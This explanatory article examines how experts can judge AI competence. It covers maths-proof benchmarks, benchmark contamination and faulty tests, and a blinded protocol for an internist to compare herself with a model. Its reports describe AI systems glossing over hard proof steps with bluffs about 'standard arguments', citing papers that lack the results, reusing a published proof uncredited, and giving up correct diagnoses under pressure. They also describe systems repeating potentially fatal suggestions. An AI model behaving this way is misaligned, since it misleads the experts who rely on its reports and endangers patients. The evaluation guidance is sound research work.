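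The failures help explain why fluent proofs are hard to judge. The systems tended to write out routine steps in great detail and skim over the hardest ones, sometimes claiming that these followed from "standard arguments", so a reader who checked only the detailed parts would have found nothing wrong. Some also cited papers that didn't contain the required results.

Some correct solutions were less original than they looked. Richard Schwartz had solved a problem about paper Möbius bands after working on it off and on for about four years, and he set a variation on it. Three systems solved the variation by adapting his published proof, and two of them kept his labels for the parts of the diagram without citing his paper. But on another problem, one system found a correct proof that differed from the human one and impressed the referees.

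Four months later, on 14 October, First Proof (2026) published higher scores on a third batch of ten problems, whose human proofs were up to 12 pages long. Each problem was solved by at least one system, not counting faults in the writing and citations.

| System | Language models it used | Correct solutions out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra Pro, GPT-6 Astra and others | 9 |
| OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
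| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Anthropic's Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 (and no answer to 5) |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 |

Siege left half the problems unanswered because wrong answers could now lose points. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) explains that referees scored correctness from −1 to 1 and gave unanswered problems zero. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, a system that is right with probability p can expect p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 points from answering, so it should answer only if p is above one half. The rule rewards systems that accurately judge how likely they are to be right, which also matters to an expert who would otherwise spend days on a hopeless proof.

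Three of Siege's five answers were correct, compared with seven of Astra's ten. Siege's caution therefore did not clearly make its answers more reliable, though ten problems are too few to be sure.

The improvement since June is also hard to measure exactly. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against combining the second and third batches into one success rate, because the problems and scoring changed. But OpenAI's model and ProofCouncil each solved two more problems than in the previous batch, and both cost less to run. Astra's ten attempts cost $36, compared with $117 for ChatGPT 5.5 Pro in the second batch.

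Neither batch shows directly whether a model is better than a mathematician. Problems were included only if people had already solved them, so the human score is 100% by design. The contributors also chose problems from their own research and often spent weeks on them. Most of them would probably struggle to solve even one of the other nine problems in 24 hours. Astra therefore seems well ahead of any individual mathematician in the range of problems it can solve in a day, but it may still be behind the specialist on a given problem.

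The organisers tested only proof writing. Abouzaid and colleagues consider finding good conjectures and definitions at least as important, but say they have no concrete proposals for testing it.

### How many attempts does a success take?

A mathematician who receives one correct proof may not know how many wrong ones someone discarded. *Bolzano* (2026) reports on a system using GPT-5.5 that tried to solve 420 problems from papers at STOC 2026, a theoretical computer science conference. The system flagged 41 of its answers as promising. Its developers report only four solutions, which they checked carefully and the papers' authors verified. That is about 1% of the problems, though some of the other 37 promising answers may also be correct.

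OpenAI's release of October 2026 involved many more attempts. Its model solved 372 of about 4,000 problems, or roughly 9%, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026). These were hard problems that people had left unsolved, and few mathematicians solve even one such problem in a few weeks, so 9% is an extraordinary result. But someone who gave the model one of these problems should still have expected it to fail. OpenAI has not said which problems the model failed to solve, so mathematicians can't tell where its weaknesses are.

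### What a checkable proof can settle

A specialist can check a proof without trusting the person or model that wrote it, as Isaac Rajagopal did with the proof Timothy Gowers obtained. But checking by hand is slow, so mathematicians increasingly use Lean, a programming language for writing proofs. A Lean file states a theorem precisely and gives every step of the argument. A small program then accepts the proof only if each step follows from the previous ones by fixed rules, however confident or elegant the argument sounds.

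On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof, developed with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The Lean version had 17 million lines, far too many for anyone to read. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that the organisations that maintain Lean and Mathlib, its main library of mathematics, certified the proof a day later after running it through several independent checkers.

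Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". His report has much stronger support than most expert reports because a program confirmed the result. He works for Claude's developer and used an internal version of the model, but neither fact could make an incorrect proof pass the program's check. However, the check can't confirm how he and Claude divided the work. International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) says that he directed the project towards a promising approach before Claude's advances went beyond his command of some of the mathematics. So far, the only evidence for that account is his own description.

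A person still has to check that the theorem stated in Lean is the one mathematicians care about. For example, Goldbach's conjecture states that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If someone wrote "odd" instead of "prime" in Lean, the theorem would be trivial, since any such number is 1 plus an odd number. Lean would rightly accept the proof, but Goldbach's conjecture would remain open. For the Riemann hypothesis, two tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched the statement already in Mathlib.

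The written explanation can also differ from the formal proof. A team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that OpenAI's Lean proof for the Navier–Stokes problem doesn't match the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), but no program has checked the argument in the paper.

Only 127 of OpenAI's 372 solutions in October came with a formal proof. OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts, and all three lacked Lean proofs (thezvi, 2026, *New Math from OpenAI*).

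A correct proof also isn't necessarily new. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. The model had actually found existing solutions that the keeper of the problem list didn't know about (SiliconANGLE, 2026). This showed wide knowledge of the literature, which is useful, but it didn't show better reasoning than that of mathematicians.

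Programmers can check much of a model's work with tests, though a test covers only the situations someone thought of. Data analysts can check the arithmetic in a similar way, but they can't use a program to determine whether yield per hectare was the right measure. In Anthropic's farm experiment, analysts usually followed the agent on choices of that sort.

### How benchmark scores mislead

A model that has seen the answers during training will score too high. OpenAI raised this concern about ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5% on the original benchmark but only 5.5% on a new version based on flaws from the previous three months. Astra's score fell from 100% to 39.0%. Leaked answers may not explain the whole drop, because the new flaws may also be harder to exploit. But someone who saw only the original scores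 would have greatly overestimated how well both models could exploit new flaws.

Faulty questions can make a score too low. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real programming problems, with hidden tests that check whether a system has fixed a bug. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, discussed in Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). At least 59.4% of the 138, or about 82 problems, had tests that rejected correct solutions. A programmer who solved all 500 problems correctly could therefore lose up to 16% of the marks.

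The same audit found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, which makes high scores especially suspicious. A test may require a detail that the problem never mentions, such as a particular function name. A model that remembers the published solution would pass a test that a good programmer would fail for not knowing the name.

FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems, also contained errors. Epoch AI, which runs it, corrected 42% of the problems in June 2026, as it explains in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. If the official answer to a problem is wrong, a correct answer gets no credit, so scores from before and after the correction are not directly comparable.

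Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected version of the hardest tier. This shows that it is very good at such problems, but a benchmark that a model has almost completed can't measure further progress. The same is true of GPQA Diamond, a set of advanced science questions on which six recent models in OpenAI's table scored between 92.6% and 96.0%. The same six models differed much more on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work at a computer's command line. Their scores there ranged from 19.1% to 57.9%.

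A benchmark can also make a weakness look permanent. ARC-AGI-3 consists of game-like puzzles that come without instructions but that untrained people can solve. When it appeared in March 2026, the best models scored less than 1%. By September, Astra had solved most of it.

Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 depends on the harness. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), published by the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, gives two scores. Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness that the foundation uses to compare models, and 99.9% in a harness with OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in memory. The higher score may be closer to what OpenAI's customers get, but the standard score is better for comparing Astra with its competitors. OpenAI's table lists the 99.9% next to 30.2% for Claude Opus 5, a gap of about 70 points. With Astra's standard score, the gap is less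 than half as large.

A more elaborate harness doesn't always improve a model's results. ProofCouncil and MerLean were both built on Astra, according to First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026). ProofCouncil solved two more problems than Astra alone but cost $1,888 instead of $36, while MerLean solved three fewer. An expert's report about "Astra" could therefore describe systems with very different abilities.

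### Uneven ability

Even an accurate score on a fair benchmark is only an average. In 2024, Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, coined the term "jagged intelligence" for the way models do some things extremely well and fail badly at others. He argued that in people, by contrast, knowledge and problem-solving skills are closely related and develop together from birth to adulthood. The Indian Express reports that, after models had excelled at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a software engineer told several chatbots that he needed to take his car to a repair shop 50 metres away and asked whether to walk or drive. They told him to walk, even though he needed to get the car to the shop.

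Newer models may well answer this correctly, but their performance is still uneven. In OpenAI's September table, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 73.8% on the programming benchmark DeepSWE, almost matching Astra's 74.1%. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, it scored only a third as much as Astra.

The way developers train the models may partly explain this. They can have a model work through thousands of mathematics problems and reward the methods that lead to the right answer. This is harder for tasks without a clear right answer, such as choosing a research question. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* raised the same possibility after the Riemann proof, suggesting that models might solve the hardest problems in mathematics but still struggle to plan a wedding. That is speculation, though the results of Kirgis and colleagues point in the same direction.

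Performance is also uneven within a single field, and how hard people find a problem is an unreliable guide to whether a model will solve it. In First Proof's second batch, no system made substantial progress on a geometry problem that had taken Larry Guth of MIT about two weeks, working on it a third of the time. The problem that led to the impressive new proof had taken three mathematicians four to five weeks. ChatGPT 5.6 Pro has twice solved, at the first attempt, a problem that Gowers had spent considerable time on, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* (2026).

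This makes it risky to infer from a high average that a model is right in a particular case, especially when experts consult it mainly about unusual cases. Suppose that 90 of every 100 patients have a common form of a disease and ten have a rare one.

| Correct decisions | Model | Physician |
|---|---|---|
| Common form | 95% | 87% |
| Rare form | 45% | 77% |
| All patients (90% common, 10% rare) | 90% | 86% |
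| Patients the physician asks about (half common, half rare) | 70% | 82% |

A benchmark with a representative sample of patients would correctly show that the model is better on average. But the cases a physician brings to the model aren't representative. If half of those cases are rare, the model is right in 70% of all the cases they bring, and the physician in 82%. A physician who knew only the benchmark result and always followed the model would make more mistakes in the cases where they wanted help than if they had relied on their own judgment.

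## How can an expert test the impression on their own cases?

A physician can find out how a model would do on their own patients by recording whether they or the model was right. A benchmark can't measure this. Most people try a quicker test. In *I Invented a Headache to Test AI. Here’s What I Found*, Dubois, a physician, describes telling ChatGPT that he had hand pain and a severe headache. It gave him lists of advice and never asked a question. One reply suggested lying down in a dark room, although such a headache can come from bleeding in the brain.

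A test like this can reveal a fault but not how often it occurs. Dubois had no headache, so there was no correct diagnosis, and no other physician answered the same question. The wording also mattered, because ChatGPT did ask its questions first when he told it to.

### Keeping the record

Suppose an internist believes that a model is better than she is at naming the cause of unexplained symptoms. She could test this in six steps:

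1. She writes down the question, what will count as a right answer, and how many cases she will include.
2. From a set date, she takes every suitable patient in the order they arrive.
3. For each patient, she writes down her answer and her confidence in it before anyone consults the model.
4. A colleague gives the model the same facts in a new session, without her answer.
5. The colleague saves both answers in the same short format, with the date, the exact model and its settings.
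6. When the outcome is known, someone who can't tell whose answer is whose marks each one right or wrong.

A programmer could do the same with bug reports, naming the faulty file before anyone finds the fix, and an analyst could do it with sales forecasts.

The second step keeps her from choosing the cases she remembers. In *STARD 2015*, a 30-item checklist for studies of diagnostic tests, Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues (2015) ask researchers to report whether their patients formed a consecutive, random or convenience series. *Four-Dimensional Flow MRI of Abdominal Veins*, a review of scanning studies, used QUADAS-2, a common set of rules under which the risk of bias is high if the patients were neither consecutive nor random. The internist can also tick a box for each patient on whom she would have wanted advice, and check later whether the model does as well on those patients as on the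 rest.

STARD also covers the intended number of cases and the handling of unclear results. If the internist checks the tally after every patient and stops once the model is ahead, she may have stopped during a lucky streak. If she decides how to handle unclear results only after seeing them, she can drop the ones she dislikes.

The model has to answer without seeing the expert's opinion, because it may otherwise repeat that opinion. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, in 21 configurations, on 61 published hospital cases. The models answered once from the case alone and once after reading a clinician's reasoning, with instructions to do their own analysis. Their lists of possible diagnoses shared at least three items with an expert's list in 65.8% of runs when they hadn't read it and 93.5% when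 they had. When the clinician's list lacked the correct diagnosis, reading it made the models name that diagnosis 5.4 percentage points less often on average, and GPT-4o 29.8 points less often.

A new session may not be enough if the system remembers earlier conversations, so the colleague should switch that memory off. The colleague should also remove guesses such as "probably viral" from the notes. Even then, the test doesn't cover the examination, because the internist has already chosen which facts to collect.

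The internist should not read the model's answers until the end of the test, because she might learn from them and start to answer as the model does. But the patient's safety matters more than the test, so if the model's answer mentions a danger she may have missed, the colleague should tell her immediately. Her original answer stays in the record, with a note that the warning may have changed the treatment.

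Patients and clients keep their right to confidentiality in an informal test. The internist should ask her hospital which AI systems may receive patient data and whether the test needs ethical approval. Removing names may not be enough, since an age, a rare disease and an admission date can identify someone. The facts of an unusual dispute can likewise identify a lawyer's client. Changing a few details may protect the person but can also change the right answer.

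### Why disagreements decide the result

A *disagreement case* is one where the expert and the model gave different answers before either saw the other's. When they give the same answer, both are right or both are wrong, so the case can't show that either is better.

Suppose the internist records 60 cases and disagrees with the model in 20. The model is right in 12 of these, she is right in five, and neither is right in three. They agree in the other 40, and are right in 34 and wrong in six.

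| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Internist right | 34 | 5 |
| Internist wrong | 12 | 9 |

The model is right in 46 cases (77%) and the internist in 39 (65%). The model's lead of seven comes entirely from the disagreements, where only the model was right in 12 cases and only the internist in five. If all 40 shared answers had been right, the scores would have been 52 and 45, and the lead would still be seven. The internist therefore needs the outcomes of only the 20 disagreements to compare herself with the model. She needs the outcomes of the 40 shared answers to learn how often both were wrong, because agreement can easily hide a shared error.

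McNemar's exact test shows whether chance could explain the lead. It uses only the 17 cases in which exactly one side was right. If the two are equally good, each of these cases is like the toss of a fair coin, and the probability of a split at least as uneven as 12 to 5, in either direction, is:

p = 2 × [C(17,0) + C(17,1) + … + C(17,5)] / 2¹⁷ = 2 × 9,402 / 131,072 ≈ 0.14

Here C(17,k) is the number of ways to pick k cases out of 17. Two equally good diagnosticians would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in seven, so the internist has shown neither that the model is better nor that the two are equal. The data are compatible with the model winning anywhere from about 44% to 90% of such cases in the long run.

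With twice as many cases and the same proportions, the split would be 24 to 10 and p would be about 0.02. When the numbers are this small, one wrongly marked outcome could also change the result. If one of the internist's five wins had gone to the model, the split would have been 13 to 4 and p would have been 0.049, just below the conventional limit of 0.05. With only five decisive cases, even a 5 to 0 split gives a p of about 0.06.

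A large set of cases may include few decisive ones. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, discuss a study that recorded the response of 161 cancer patients before and after a treatment. Only 22 patients' responses changed, 16 for the better and six for the worse, and the exact test gave a p-value of 0.053.

Fagerland and colleagues advise against the exact test because it is too cautious. Across the 9,595 scenarios they examined, it raised a false alarm in about 2% of trials on average when there was no real difference, although the limit allows 5%. They recommend the "mid-p" version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the two-sided p-value. Its false alarm rate never went above 5% in their scenarios. *TRIAGE*, a guide to evaluating medical AI, describes it as often preferred in small and moderate samples. For the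 internist's 60 cases, the mid-p value is about 0.10, so her conclusion stays the same. For the cancer patients, it is 0.035, which is below the limit. She should choose which version of the test to use before she sees the results.

### Controls that expose fluency

The record shows who was right. A few extra trials, separate from the 60 cases, can show whether the model's writing influenced the internist's impression of it.

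A colleague can also give 20 of the cases to a much weaker model, then shuffle all the answers and remove the models' names. Before the outcomes are known, the internist marks each answer that seems better than her own. Suppose she marks 14 of the strong model's answers and 12 of the weaker one's, and the outcomes later show that the weaker model is worse than she is. Her impressions are then weak evidence that a model is better than she is, because the weaker model impressed her almost as often as the strong one did. If she had marked only three of the weaker model's answers, her impressions would deserve much more weight.

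The colleague can also ask a question with a false premise. *Quantum-Audit* (Afane, Mao and colleagues, 2026) asked models which optimisation technique works best "given that Shor's algorithm provides exponential speedup for all NP-complete problems". Shor's algorithm solves a few specific problems, such as finding the factors of a number, so the right response is to reject the question. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 84% on the multiple-choice questions, compared with an average of 74% for human experts. But it corrected only 65.7% of the false premises, and no other model did better.

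A reader may not notice such a failure, because the reply sounds normal. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) tested five models on 1,000 real questions from an internet forum, half of which contained a false assumption. The models' confidence in their answers was almost useless for telling the two halves apart.

The way the colleague asks also affects the result. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing but Not Correcting*, presented 300 false claims to models, first alone and then inside a routine task with an instruction to avoid extra comments. GPT-5.1 corrected 96% of the claims when they appeared alone and 10% when they appeared inside the task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 corrected 99% and 68%. Chen and colleagues prepared up to ten versions of the task for each claim, so a single request might go uncorrected less often than these figures suggest. Still, a model that corrects "apixaban is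 safe with a mechanical heart valve" may leave the same error in place when someone asks it to shorten a leaflet. The colleague should therefore hide the false premise in the kind of request the internist normally makes.

How firmly the user states the premise also affects the model's answer. Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) found this effect even in reasoning models, which left 26–42% of false assumptions unchallenged (*Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*).

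*Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) gives a reply 1 if it corrects or rejects the premise, or reframes the question appropriately, and 0 if it carries on as if the premise were true. The colleague should also include sound questions, since a model that objects to everything would otherwise get full marks. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) used both kinds of question to test a small model that runs on the user's own device. The model invented answers to 69% of 110 questions with false premises but wrongly refused only 0.7% of 150 sound ones, so it wasn't cautious in general.

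Models differ a great deal on such questions. Arena describes a benchmark of 100 nonsense questions from law, medicine and other fields. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 and 4.6 models did far better on it than any other developer's models. A good result shows that a model checks what people tell it, which is useful, but not that it knows more than the internist.

A third control is to argue the same case from both sides. The colleague argues for the internist's diagnosis in one new session and for the model's in another. If the model agrees both times, its agreement can't serve as a second opinion. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026) supplies increasingly forceful objections, from "Are you sure about your previous answer?" to invented studies and guidelines. Lopez and colleagues argued for the correct diagnosis when a model had chosen a wrong one, and for a plausible wrong diagnosis when it had chosen correctly.

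| Model | Gave up a wrong diagnosis for the right one | Gave up the right diagnosis for a wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 97% |
| GPT-5 without reasoning | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 26–28% | 6–7% |
| Qwen3 with reasoning | 12% | 7% |

GPT-4o changed its diagnosis in response to almost any argument. GPT-5 with reasoning rarely gave up a correct diagnosis, but it also kept most of its wrong ones, so a model's persistence doesn't prove that its diagnosis is correct. These models are no longer current, and the table shows that a change of settings alone can turn a model that readily changes its answers into one that rarely does, so the internist has to test the version she uses.

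Finally, the colleague can run some cases several times, each time in a new session. Lopez and colleagues ran each case 20 times. In one experiment, the clinician's notes included harmful suggestions, some of them potentially fatal. On average, models repeated 32% of the potentially fatal suggestions at least once, but only 5% in more than half of the runs. An answer that appears in three runs out of ten deserves less trust than one that appears every time. But a model can also make the same mistake every time, and GPT-4o repeated about 30% of the potentially fatal suggestions in most of its runs.

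### Scoring confidence

The Brier score helps show whether anyone's confidence deserves trust, which a count of right and wrong answers is too coarse to do. The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed it in 1950 for weather forecasts. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

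The internist and the model should forecast the same event. If each only rates their confidence in their own answer, someone who is always wrong and always says "0% sure" gets a perfect score. Suppose that in five invented cases, they both estimate the chance that a scan will show a blood clot.

| Scan result | Internist | Squared error | Model | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clot | 90% | 0.01 | 95% | 0.0025 |
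| Clot | 80% | 0.04 | 95% | 0.0025 |
| No clot | 70% | 0.49 | 95% | 0.9025 |
| No clot | 30% | 0.09 | 5% | 0.0025 |
| No clot | 20% | 0.04 | 5% | 0.0025 |
| Brier score | | 0.13 | | 0.18 |

Both the internist and the model leaned the right way in every case but the third. The internist scored better because she was less certain when she was wrong. Five forecasts illustrate the arithmetic but are too few to show who forecasts better. If the third scan had shown a clot, the model would have scored better, with less than 0.01 to her 0.05.

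An expert can expect the best score if she reports the probability she believes. If the internist believes the chance of a clot is 70% and says so, her expected squared error is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, compared with 0.30 if she claims to be certain of a clot.

A good Brier score depends on both calibration and telling patients with clots from those without. To check calibration alone, she needs far more than five cases. The small model in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* would fail this check, because its confidence was close to 100% almost regardless of its accuracy. The Brier score is also a poor measure for rare events. If one patient in 100 has a disease, a forecaster who always says 0% scores an excellent 0.01 but misses the one patient who has it.

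### When outcomes are missing or the model changes

Even a clear result applies only to this internist and her kind of patient. She may also have taken more care than usual because she knew her diagnoses would be scored. A team can repeat the test with each member, but it should report each member's results separately, since one weak diagnostician could account for most of the model's lead.

The decision can also change the outcome. If the internist suspects bacterial pneumonia and prescribes an antibiotic, the patient's recovery doesn't prove her right, because a viral infection might have cleared up anyway. Bossuyt and colleagues therefore ask researchers to report any treatment between the test and the outcome.

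Outcomes that nobody looked for are harder to notice. If the internist thinks a clot is unlikely, she may not order a scan, and then she won't learn that the model was right to suggest a clot. Under the QUADAS-2 rules, a study has a high risk of bias when it leaves patients out of the analysis or checks some of them by a different standard. Following every patient for three months would help. A colleague could also supply old cases whose outcomes the internist doesn't know, although the treating physician's decisions will have shaped those records as well.

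Some questions never get a clear outcome, such as whether a contract is well drafted or whether an analyst chose the right measure. Experts can sometimes replace such a question with a checkable prediction, for example that the other side will object to a particular clause. Otherwise they need a blinded comparison with several judges, which measures the judges' preferences.

Collecting sixty cases may take months, and the developer may replace the model in the meantime. If the system lets users select a dated version, the colleague should use the same one throughout. If the model changes halfway, the results for each version belong in separate tables, because a combined score would describe neither. The colleague can also save the case descriptions and give them to the new model later. The internist's original answers remain valid, so this second test takes an afternoon instead of months,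 but it works only if the developer hasn't used the cases and their outcomes for training.
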